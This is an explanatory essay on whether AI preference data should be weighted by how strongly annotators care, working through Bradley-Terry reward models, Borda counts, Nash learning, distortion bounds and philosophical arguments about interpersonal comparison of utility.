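# Weighting Preference Data for AI Alignment by Intensity of Preference

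## What is preference data, and what does it leave out?

Preference data is a record of people's judgments about which of two AI responses, or which of two principles for an AI, is better. Companies that build chatbots train them partly on such records. Once a language model can write fluently, training on these judgments steers it towards answers that people like. Each judgment normally has the same weight in training, however much the person cared. Weighting preference data by intensity would make a judgment count for more when the person has more at stake. That raises a technical question, whether anyone can measure how much people care, and a moral one, whether a strong preference deserves more weight than a weak one.

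### From a judgment to a trained model

Preference data comes from annotators, who may be paid labellers, ordinary users or members of the public. In the simplest set-up, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this method is used because nobody can write down a formula for what people value, and because it is far easier to tell a good response from a bad one than to write a good one. The label records only which response the annotator judged better, and both may be wrong.

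Developers then fit a reward model, a second neural network that gives each response a score. The fitting rests on an assumption that goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

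Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Fitting the network means adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Because the network takes the text of the prompt and the response as input, it can also score responses that no annotator saw. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert lists some of what goes into that single score: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the annotator's culture, and even the interface on the annotator's screen.

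In the last step, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*).

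A constitution, a written set of principles for training a model, serves a similar purpose in a different way. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them in January 2026 and explained that Claude uses it to produce training material, including "rankings of possible responses". In that case, a model uses the principles to compare responses, and people's preferences enter earlier, when someone, usually the developer, chooses the principles. In a few experiments, members of the public have helped write them. Anthropic also still uses human comparisons, and its June 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

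### What a comparison leaves out

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. We can't tell from these choices which preference is stronger. Data of this kind is ordinal, meaning that it contains only the order of the options. Cardinal data also contains how much better one option is than the other. The paper defines the strength of a preference, also called its intensity, as the difference between the utilities of the two options, where utility is the value of an outcome to the person concerned.

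Annotators can often indicate how much better they think one response is than another, and developers sometimes ask them to. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale that ran from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert reports that the developers reduced the answers to a binary signal, A won or B won, before training the reward model. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey from August 2026, finds that most large training pipelines still rely mainly on two-way labels. It also contains a partial defence of them. In an analysis of HelpSteer3, a dataset with scores and written comments as well as choices, the two-way labels already carried most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, and the scores added only a little. But the analysis tested how well the direction of preference could be recovered, which two-way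 labels already record, and did not test the strength of preference.

How much better one outcome is than another matters whenever a gain in one place means a loss in another. Kaufmann and colleagues imagine an AI system that must choose between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. The three outcomes are easy to rank, but the right choice depends on the odds and on how much better each outcome is than the next. Strength of preference can also fill in missing comparisons. If a person strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, they must prefer B to C, even if they were never asked to compare the two.

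Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply the point to whole models. In their example, Model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100. Model B makes small improvements on two other prompts, such as in spelling and style, which are worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons even though Model A is much better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the most preferred available model from ordinal comparisons alone. Two people can agree on every comparison but disagree about which prompts matter, so that one prefers Model A overall and the other prefers Model B. Because their recorded choices are identical, any method must give them both the same model, which will be the wrong model for one of them.

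There is an obvious reply. Bradley-Terry scores are numbers with distances between them, and a response that wins 95 per cent of its comparisons gets a bigger lead than one that wins 60 per cent, so perhaps the frequency of a choice already reveals its strength. Whitfill and Slocum answer with a pair of cases. In one, two responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the other, one response contains accurate health information and its rival contains dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everybody picks the better response both times, so the formula yields much the same gap for a typo as for a threat to someone's health. (Besides, real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any given pair, and a single choice is not a frequency.)

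Khorasani and colleagues state the difficulty algebraically. Let $q$ stand for the noise on a given prompt, that is, how erratic people's choices are when they answer it. The formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)/q}}$$

Two-way choices reveal only the ratio of the gap to the noise, because multiplying both by the same number leaves the probability unchanged. If 88 per cent of choices go to A, the gap may be 2 with noise of 1, or 20 with noise of 10.

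### Intensity and confidence

That ratio conflates intensity of preference and confidence, which is how sure a person is of a judgment.

In the spelling error example, the annotator is certain which response is better but hardly cares, so confidence is high and intensity is low. The opposite happens when a patient compares two answers that recommend different treatments for a serious illness. One treatment would leave the patient far better off, but the patient cannot tell which. The patient may click on an answer hesitantly even though a lot is at stake.

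In everyday choices, confidence and intensity tend to rise and fall together, which is probably why people confuse them. In the experiments behind *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, participants reported higher confidence when the two items differed more in value, both when they chose what they liked and when they chose what they disliked. But Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, argue that a choice can be hard either because the options are close in value or because the person is unsure what each is worth. They measured this certainty in three ways and found that it influenced how consistently people chose, how confident they felt and how long they took. Confidence is therefore a fallible clue to intensity, and a developer who used it as a substitute would give too much weight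 to the typo and too little to the patient.

### What a weight can be for

In training, a weight is a number that multiplies one comparison's contribution to the fit. Equal-weight annotation gives every comparison a weight of 1. A weight of 3 has the same effect as entering the comparison three times. "Weighting by intensity" can refer to quite different uses of these weights.

A developer may weight the medical prompt above the spelling prompt on behalf of one person, who thinks it matters more. Whitfill and Slocum have this use in mind. They take the preference to be the developer's own, and say in a footnote that they are therefore not dealing with social choice, the problem of combining many people's preferences. Weighting prompts this way doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's.

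Weighting some people above others on one question is more contentious. When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, those with more at stake get more say. Such disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two public datasets and found disagreement on about 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair, and on 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair. Weighting people by intensity assumes interpersonal comparability, meaning that one person's gain can be put on the same scale as another's. Without that assumption, the claim that one person cares more than another has no clear meaning.

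Giving more weight to answers that annotators are surer of helps make preference data more accurate. Some annotators misread a response or lack the knowledge to judge it, and if they know they are guessing, giving their answers less weight should reduce errors in the data. But this weighting doesn't help resolve disagreements between annotators who are all sure of their answers and want different things.

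### The college-advice chatbot

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a dispute of that kind. A company offers a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions, and trains it on customer feedback, including whether customers want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority gains slightly, but poorer students lose information they rely on to work out how they can afford college.

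Some numbers make the conflict easier to follow. Suppose that the chatbot has 100 users, and that all of them know what they want.

| Group | Users | Effect on each if the chatbot mentions the grant | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer students | 80 | −1 | −80 |
| Poorer students | 20 | +10 | +200 |

The vote is 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant, even though the total gain from mentioning it is 200 and the total loss is 80. These numbers are illustrative. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80 per cent of users might be high-income, but they give no figures for the gains and losses.

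Fit Bradley-Terry scores to those 100 votes with equal weights, and leaving the grant out scores 1.39 higher than mentioning it (the natural logarithm of 80/20). The gap would be the same if each poorer student stood to gain a thousand units, or a tenth of a unit. If each vote instead has a weight equal to the units at stake, the contest is 80 against 200, and mentioning the grant comes out ahead by 0.92. Weighting by confidence leaves the original result in place, since all the users are equally sure. (With more than two options, equal weighting amounts to an old voting rule, the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove.)

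The example favors intensity weights in some respects. It assumes that the 1 and the 10 are known and on a common scale, but in practice somebody would have to measure them. It also rules out the easiest remedy, which is to give the chatbot access to each user's income. The chatbot could then mention the grant only to those who might qualify, and the conflict would mostly disappear. The conflict arises because income affects the feedback but is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information "hidden context". The totals also depend on how strongly the minority feels, not on what it wants. Twenty users who passionately want the chatbot to preach their creed to everybody would win by the same margin as twenty who need money for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

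### Four kinds of scheme and three tests

Equal-weight annotation counts each user's choice once and ignores everything else about the preference. With graded ratings, annotators mark how much better a response is, and with confidence-weighted labels, they mark how sure they are. The mark then sets the weight of the choice. Willingness to pay measures a preference as the most money a person says they would give, or does give, for the better response. Quadratic voting gives each person a budget of voice credits, usually equal for all, to spend across several issues. Casting $v$ votes on one issue takes $v^2$ credits, so ten votes on the grant would take 100 credits.

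One test for all of these, drawn from the grant, is whether a minority with a great deal at stake can prevail over a majority with very little. Another is whether they resist manipulation, because annotators who learn that strong feelings carry extra weight have a reason to exaggerate theirs. A third is whether wealth distorts the result, so that a rich student's mild irritation can outbid a poor student's need.

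## What happens to strong preferences when every label counts the same?

When every label counts the same, some evidence of strong preferences remains in how consistently people choose and in how many other responses a person would rank between two options. Social choice theorists have worked out how much this evidence reveals, and how badly a chatbot can serve its users when developers have only this to rely on.

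### Reading strength from frequency

Turned round, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the gap between two scores as the logarithm of the odds:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

A response that wins 99 per cent of its comparisons gets a lead of 4.6. This could work quite well for a single person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if one person judged the same pairs enough times, the judgments would reveal that person's utilities, apart from an arbitrary starting point.

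Real preference data rarely contains such repeats. Even if it did, it would be very hard to measure differences between responses that lose nearly every comparison, such as the spelling error and the dangerous medical advice. A response that loses 99 times in 100 should score 2.3 points above one that loses 999 times in 1,000, but distinguishing them would take hundreds of judgments of the same pair.

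Pooling many people's choices adds another problem, because the frequency of a choice then reflects both hesitation within individuals and disagreement between them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), that an even split may come from a population that doesn't care or from two camps that care a great deal.

Applying the formula to each person separately shows what pooling does to a strong preference. The gap in scores is replaced by the gap between that person's own utilities, which run from 0 to 1, multiplied by β, a measure of how reliably choices follow utilities (the inverse of the noise $q$ in the previous section). In the college-advice chatbot example, the stakes of 1 and 10 become 0.1 and 1 to fit this scale. If β = 5, a richer student votes against mentioning the grant 62 per cent of the time, and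 a poorer student votes for it 99 per cent of the time. The poorer student has ten times as much at stake but moves the result only about four times as far from 50 per cent. The vote, which was 80 to 20 when all the users were sure of themselves, becomes a tie, even though mentioning the grant would still do two and a half times as much good as harm.

Hesitation carries information about strength, but the logistic curve compresses it. If the chance of choosing A rose linearly with the utility gap, the pooled frequency would give the average gap exactly. But the logistic curve flattens as the gap widens, so each extra unit of utility changes that chance less than the one before. If people never hesitate, their votes contain no information about strength.

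### The Borda count inside the reward model

When people rank more than two responses, the order can also reflect the strength of their preferences. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the responses it might be compared with. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators differ, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace a version of the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

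Their proof is short. At the best fit, nudging the score of any one response up or down cannot improve the fit. For a set of $m$ responses, with a response's comparison against itself counting as a tie, that condition works out as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z} P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{z} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_y - r_z)}}$$

The left side is the actual average win rate of response $y$, which is its Borda score. The right side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict. Because the prediction rises whenever $r_y$ rises, the response with the higher Borda score must also have the higher fitted score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons that pair responses at random, and a reward model that can give every response its own score.

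If annotators could instead report their utilities as numbers, the developer could fit scores by least-squares regression, which minimises the squared errors. Each response's score would then be the average of its reported utilities. In the grant example, mentioning the grant raises users' average utility by 1.2 on the original scale, so regression would favour mentioning it, while the Borda count of the 80 to 20 vote favours leaving it out.

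Siththaranjan and colleagues also show when the two methods rank responses differently. Regression averages people's utilities. The Borda count first converts each utility into a percentile, the share of responses that the person likes less, and then averages the percentiles. A response that would change one person's life therefore counts no more than one that is merely another person's favourite, because each is at the top of that person's list. The two methods rank the responses in the same order if opinions are spread around the average in the same way for every response. The grant doesn't meet this condition, because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about, say, a list of application deadlines. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover regression's ranking from comparisons alone in every case.

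### A worked example

Suppose 60 people rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D, and 40 people rank them B, C, D, A. Under the usual form of the Borda count, a response gets 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and 0 for each last.

| Response | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| B | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 140 |
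| D | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins comfortably, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. B also wins when Bradley-Terry scores are fitted to all the comparisons. Its score is about 0.8 higher than A's, which implies that B would beat A nearly 70 per cent of the time, but it actually does so 40 per cent of the time.

The majority loses because the minority ranks the two responses further apart. The 60 people who prefer A each place it one step above B, which gives A a lead of 60 points, but the other 40 each place A three steps below B, which gives B a lead of 120. The Borda count therefore treats the number of steps between two responses as a crude sign of how much a person cares. If the 40 hate A and the 60 would be nearly as happy with B, this is the right result, and the developer gets it without asking anyone how strongly they feel.

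But the steps depend on which other responses are in the set. Without C and D, A wins by 60 to 40. If two slightly worse rewordings of A replace them, the 60 put B last while the 40 still put it first. A then gets 260 points and B gets 120, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, states the general rule that the Borda winner cannot switch from one response to another if nobody changes either the order of the two or the number of responses between them.

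Language models produce reworded copies all the time, so this matters in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who give less weight to responses that have many near neighbours. It makes the scores stable when near-copies enter the set, but the developer must first decide what makes two responses close. (These weights attach to responses and have nothing to do with how much anybody cares.)

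When several annotators judge the same pair, developers often clean the data by keeping only the majority's answer, which discards even this crude signal. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting scores to data cleaned in this way ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins all three of its contests, so the cleaning changes the winner from B to A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every such training objective amounts to a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not the developer thinks of it as one.

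Halpern and colleagues add that the Borda count tends to favour a response most people find decent over one that some love and others hate. This protects a minority from responses it detests, but makes it harder for the minority to get a response it badly wants if the majority ranks that response near the bottom.

Real reward models compute all their scores from one shared set of parameters, so changing one score changes others, and the Borda theorem holds only approximately. Halpern and colleagues report a case from work by Ge and others in which scores are weighted sums of fixed features of the responses. Even if every annotator prefers one response to another, the fitted model can rank the pair in the wrong order, because fitting the other comparisons shifts the shared parameters in the opposite direction.

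### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a number they call distortion. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that any chatbot could deliver if its developer knew everyone's utilities by the average utility that the trained chatbot delivers. A training method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always delivers the highest achievable average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it always delivers at least half of that.

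The analysis assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, so its yardstick depends on utilities being comparable between people. It also assumes that each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, that β is the same for everyone, and that unlimited comparisons are available. It treats each prompt separately, so it does not address how well a model generalises from one prompt to another.

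Under these assumptions, if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method can guarantee only about 39 per cent of the achievable average utility. For large β the bound is roughly β/2. It grows because more decisive choices reveal less about strength.

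The proof uses a population much like the chatbot's users. A small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others, while the majority gets nothing from the special response and a little from each of the others. Gölz and colleagues choose the sizes of the two groups so that every pair of responses splits the vote evenly. Each comparison is then a coin toss, so no number of comparisons can show which response is special. If the minority is a fifth of the population and the majority gets a utility of 0.1 from each of the other responses, the special response is worth 0.2 on average and each of the others 0.08. A method that has to guess among hundreds of responses will almost always miss the special one.

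If people supply two or more comparisons each, a developer could look for patterns within one person's answers. The bound still applies to any method that gives no more than an even share of the chatbot's answers to a response that loses to every other response by majority vote. This requirement is modest, and most well-regarded voting rules meet it, including the Borda count.

### Nash learning from human feedback

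Nash learning from human feedback, named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory, reaches the bound exactly. Developers estimate how often people prefer each response to each other response, rather than giving each response a single score. They then train the chatbot to play a game against rival chatbots, in which the player whose response more people prefer wins. The goal is a chatbot that wins at least as often as it loses against every possible rival. If one response beats all the others by majority, the chatbot always gives that response. If majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, it picks among the three at random. Social choice theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

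The proof of its guarantee is simple. The trained chatbot gets at least half the votes against any rival, including the chatbot with the highest average utility. Two chatbots that split the vote evenly can differ in average utility only because the logistic curve compresses strong preferences, and the bound measures that compression. Gölz and colleagues estimate that if people choose their least favourite response over their favourite one time in a hundred, β is about 4.6 and the guarantee is about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

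In the worked example, however, A beats each of its rivals by 60 to 40, so Nash learning would always give A, even if the 60 barely preferred it and the 40 hated it. The Borda count would choose B, which is the better response in that case. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the people in the example never hesitate, so β is in effect infinite and so is the bound. Nash learning protects strong preferences only to the extent that people with weak ones sometimes choose the response they like less. For example, if the 60 gained 0.1 from having A rather than B, the 40 lost 1, and β were 5, many of the 60 would choose B, and B would win by 62 to 38.

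### Standard methods, with and without a limit on drift

For ordinary RLHF, the results depend on how far training may move the chatbot from its starting point. With no limit, training pushes the chatbot towards always giving the response with the highest Borda score. The worst-case distortion is then at least about β when β is large, which is twice that of Nash learning. It is at most the square of the Nash bound.

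In practice, developers limit how far the chatbot's answers can drift from the starting model's. They measure the drift with KL divergence, which compares how likely the two models are to give each response. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under this limit, where the guarantee compares it with the best chatbot within the same limit. RLHF can do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially with β. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

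| Method | Worst case at β = 5, no limit on drift | Worst case with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.5 | The same |
| RLHF and direct preference optimization | Between 2.5 and 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound |

Gölz and colleagues illustrate the exponential loss with an example of three responses. A majority likes response *c* best and gets a little utility from *a* and none from *b*. A tiny minority wants only *b*. Almost every comparison in the data pits *a* or *b* against *c*, and both usually lose. The minority's votes give *b* slightly more wins than *a*, so *b* gets the higher score. The starting model hardly ever produces *c*, and the limit on drift from that model prevents training from making *c* common. That leaves *a* and *b*, and the chatbot ends up giving *b*. With β = 5, a minority of 3 per cent is enough to produce this result.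 If the majority gets 0.2 from *a*, the average utility of *a* is 0.19, against 0.03 for *b*.

In this case the passionate minority beats the mild majority, the reverse of what happened with the grant. Under equal weights either group can win, depending on which comparisons the developer happened to collect.

The example requires the training comparisons to include responses that the starting model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the starting model itself, a more natural arrangement. The distortion has no upper limit if the developer chooses the two responses in a pair together rather than independently, for example by pairing certain responses unusually often.

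### Averages can hide groups

Nash learning's guarantee covers the average over the whole population, so a particular group may still do badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the work of Gölz and colleagues to address this. Their method relies on information a chatbot has about its users to give different groups different mixtures of responses. The groups may overlap, and each user still supplies only one comparison. Every group then gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population, and if the members of a group share a favourite response, the group's distortion can fall close to 1.

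They tested it on the ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees. They turned the ratings into simulated choices for training, and kept some ratings back to measure how satisfied each group would be. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 when the four coffees were served at random. Methods that learned one mixture for everybody raised average satisfaction above the random level but lowered it for several groups. The result is encouraging, but coffee is a low-stakes subject, and the simulated choices in the main test followed people's ratings exactly, a setting in which the theory gives no guarantee.

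For the college-advice chatbot, this approach means finding out who might qualify for the grant, which requires no measure of intensity. It can't help when group membership is unrelated to preferences. Brodkey and colleagues show that the original lower bound then applies in full, even if the developer can choose which pairs to ask about based on earlier answers. The approach also doesn't settle disputes over a principle that has to apply to everyone.

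### Equal labels are not equal people

Some annotators supply many more labels than others. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analyse how this affects RLHF on pooled labels. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the response, and that the chatbot chooses between two responses with the probabilities that its fitted scores imply. Under these assumptions, RLHF has the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking an annotator at random for each query and following that person's choice. Each annotator's chance of being picked is their share of the labels for that query.

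Suppose each of the 20 poorer students labels the grant question five times and each of the 80 richer students labels it once. The grant now wins by 100 labels to 80. But 20 people with a trivial complaint and a lot of spare time could outvote 80 others in the same way. The number of labels a person supplies may reflect enthusiasm, or just how many hours a contractor assigned them.

A developer can give each annotator equal total weight by dividing the weight of each label by the number of labels its annotator supplied. This requires a record of who labelled what, which pooled datasets often lack. The correction may be small. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated one of its statistics with every pair counting equally and again with every annotator counting equally, and the results differed by less than a point in each category. The correction also doesn't account for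 people outside the pool of annotators.

### The case for equal weights

The best argument for equal weights is that they may lose little welfare in practice. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied a rule that gives each person an equal chance of deciding each query. In theory its losses are unbounded, and the worst case is a small group with a very strong preference against a large majority with a weak one. They applied the rule to choices that people had made about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. It lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare in all four, because that pattern of preferences didn't arise. The rule also gives people no reason to lie about their preferences, whereas intensity weights may well give them one.

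Wojtowicz and colleagues inferred the strength of each person's preferences from that person's choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula, so their estimates can't distinguish somebody who answered erratically from somebody who hardly cared. In the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 annotators, the equal-weight rule and RLHF each left some people worse off than if the chatbot had picked responses at random. The policy that maximised total welfare did too, so even perfect knowledge of intensity wouldn't have protected everybody.

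Equal weights are also simple. Annotators only have to say which response is better, so their labels avoid the noise that comes from one person's "much better" meaning something different from another's.

Developers can also learn more about how strong preferences are without asking annotators directly. Nash learning makes better use of the same labels than RLHF does. Halpern and colleagues report that, in some models, collecting two comparisons from each annotator instead of one can be enough to work out how common each kind of preference is in the population. This only requires keeping each person's answers together.

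These remedies work best when people waver over things they don't much care about, or when their answers to several questions reveal what kind of user they are. They fail in the original grant example, where all 100 users are certain, there are two options, and the developer knows nothing else about anyone.

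## Is it fair to give strong preferences more weight, and can they be compared between people?

To help the 20 poorer students in the original grant example, a developer would have to ask the users how much they care and let their answers change the result. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is fair, and economists about whether it makes sense.

### The utilitarian argument

The simplest argument for weighting preferences by intensity is that people with stronger preferences stand to gain or lose more. Jeremy Bentham judged the social interest by adding up the gains and losses of everyone affected, as the economist Amartya Sen recalls in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999). On that view, the number of people on each side matters only because each person adds a gain or loss to the total. Mentioning the grant produces a total gain of 200 and a total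 loss of 80, so the chatbot should mention it, regardless of how people vote.

Utilitarians long took for granted that people's welfare should be added up, according to *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025). In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi derived this from assumptions about gambles that don't mention adding.

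Gambles can also measure how much somebody cares. Suppose Ann likes bananas best, apples second, and coconuts least. She can have an apple for certain or take a gamble that gives her a banana with probability $p$ and otherwise a coconut. Her utility for an apple is the value of $p$ at which she doesn't mind which option she gets, on a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. A $p$ of 0.9 means she likes apples nearly as much as bananas, while at 0.1 she would give up the apple for any chance of a banana above 10%.

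In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present, the theorem has three main premises:

- Each person's evaluation of gambles fits expected utility theory, so a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- The moral evaluation of gambles fits the same theory.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

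The conclusion is that moral value is a weighted sum of people's utilities. To see why, add Bob, who likes strawberries but also puts bananas first and coconuts last, and toss a fair coin. In one gamble, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both. By the Pareto principle the gambles are equally good. Writing $V$ for moral value, with Ann's fruit first,

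$$\tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{apple, strawberry}) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{coconut, coconut}) = \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

If two coconuts count as zero, the value of pleasing both people is the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, the Pareto principle ties moral value to Ann's own utility, multiplied by some constant, and the same goes for Bob. Therefore

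$$V = w_{\text{Ann}}\,u_{\text{Ann}} + w_{\text{Bob}}\,u_{\text{Bob}}$$

Someone who cares about equality may object to the coin toss, because one gamble leaves Ann and Bob equally well or equally badly off, while the other always produces a winner and a loser. Harsanyi would answer that neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to prefer one gamble to the other, so a preference for equality here would have to serve what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement.

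Sen raised a different difficulty, that utilities derived from choices between gambles need not be proportional to how well off a person is. If utility were the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each would have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with none would have about 3.2. Adding up such utilities gives priority to people who are worse off, which Bentham did not intend. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede the point and say that Harsanyi needs a further premise, that people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, which they defend only indirectly. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem within the kind of framework Sen had developed, and argued that at least one of Sen's major objections had been answered.

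This dispute hardly matters for the grant, because giving priority to the worse off would presumably strengthen the poorer students' claim. The constants that multiply each person's utility matter much more. Harsanyi's premises imply that such constants exist, but they don't determine how many units on Ann's scale equal one unit on Bob's.

### An apathetic majority and a passionate minority

Political scientists have raised the same issue about majority rule. In *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, Kendall and Carey (1968) describe two couples deciding after dinner whether to play bridge, see a film, listen to chamber music or talk. Three of them have only mild preferences. Mr Smith is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon, and badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey write that some theorists find it obvious that Mr Smith should get his way, even if the other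 three agree on something else.

Robert Dahl posed the problem for whole countries in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), where a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and a minority almost as large strongly prefers another. Dahl thought "probably no one would advocate the Rule [majority rule] for every situation". Henry Mayo, another political scientist, conceded in 1960 that letting a lukewarm majority overrule passionate dissenters would offend common sense and fair play. But he called the case artificial and thought it would not arise, except perhaps with alienated or permanent minorities. Kendall and Carey complain that neither man gives an adequate moral justification, and point out that Dahl falls back on the value of stability.

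Their own reasons for paying attention to intensity are also partly practical. A political system that ignores it becomes unstable and loses cooperation it could have had. They explicitly reject the view that intense preferences should win just because they are intense.

The practical argument is fairly weak for a chatbot. Users who lose a vote over its answers can stop using it, but they are unlikely to threaten public order, and a company can give up on a fifth of its customers more easily than a state can give up on a fifth of its citizens. The intuition about Mr Smith applies better, but it is harder to act on with annotators than at a dinner party. His friends can see that he is tired, indulging him barely inconveniences them, and they can expect him to return the favour another evening. Annotators are usually strangers to one another and cannot see how strongly the others feel.

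### Equal standing

A vote is also a mark of status. In *Five to Four*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014) lists three usual defences of majority decision in a democracy: it is efficient, it finds the best answer, and it respects political equality. If annotators are in effect making a rule that binds everyone, giving one of them ten times the weight of another looks a lot like giving that person ten votes.

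John Stuart Mill credited Bentham with the maxim "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one", and a utilitarian can say that weighting preferences by intensity follows it, because a unit of happiness counts the same whoever has it. But a calm person would then have less influence than an excitable neighbour on every question for life, and it's hard to see why they should accept that.

Equal votes can also leave the same people losing every time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Steve Coyne, 2026) notes that majority rule is often thought to give even the losers a reason to comply, particularly when they vote on many issues and have other chances to be in the majority. But the 20 poorer students are in the minority on every question where income determines what people want.

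One way to meet both complaints is to give everyone the same total influence and let them use more of it on the questions they care about most, as quadratic voting does by giving each voter equal voice credits. The objection from equal standing therefore rules out weights that give some people more say overall, but not weights that let people choose where to use an equal say.

### Expensive tastes

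In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered someone who deliberately cultivates a taste for expensive things, such as plovers' eggs and old claret, and is then less happy than before unless they have them. A society committed to making everybody equally well off would have to give this person extra money, leaving less for people with simpler tastes. Dworkin thought that was wrong and argued that justice requires equal shares of resources instead.

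He was criticizing equality of welfare, but intensity weights have the same problem. A user who has taught himself to hate split infinitives would have more influence over the chatbot's grammar than users who had decided not to mind them. The poorer students are different, because they didn't choose their parents' income and their preferences are useful information. But a developer who sees only a 10 on a scale can't tell the two cases apart. Equal shares limit this problem too, since a user who puts much of his influence into split infinitives has less left for everything else.

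### Preferences about how others should live

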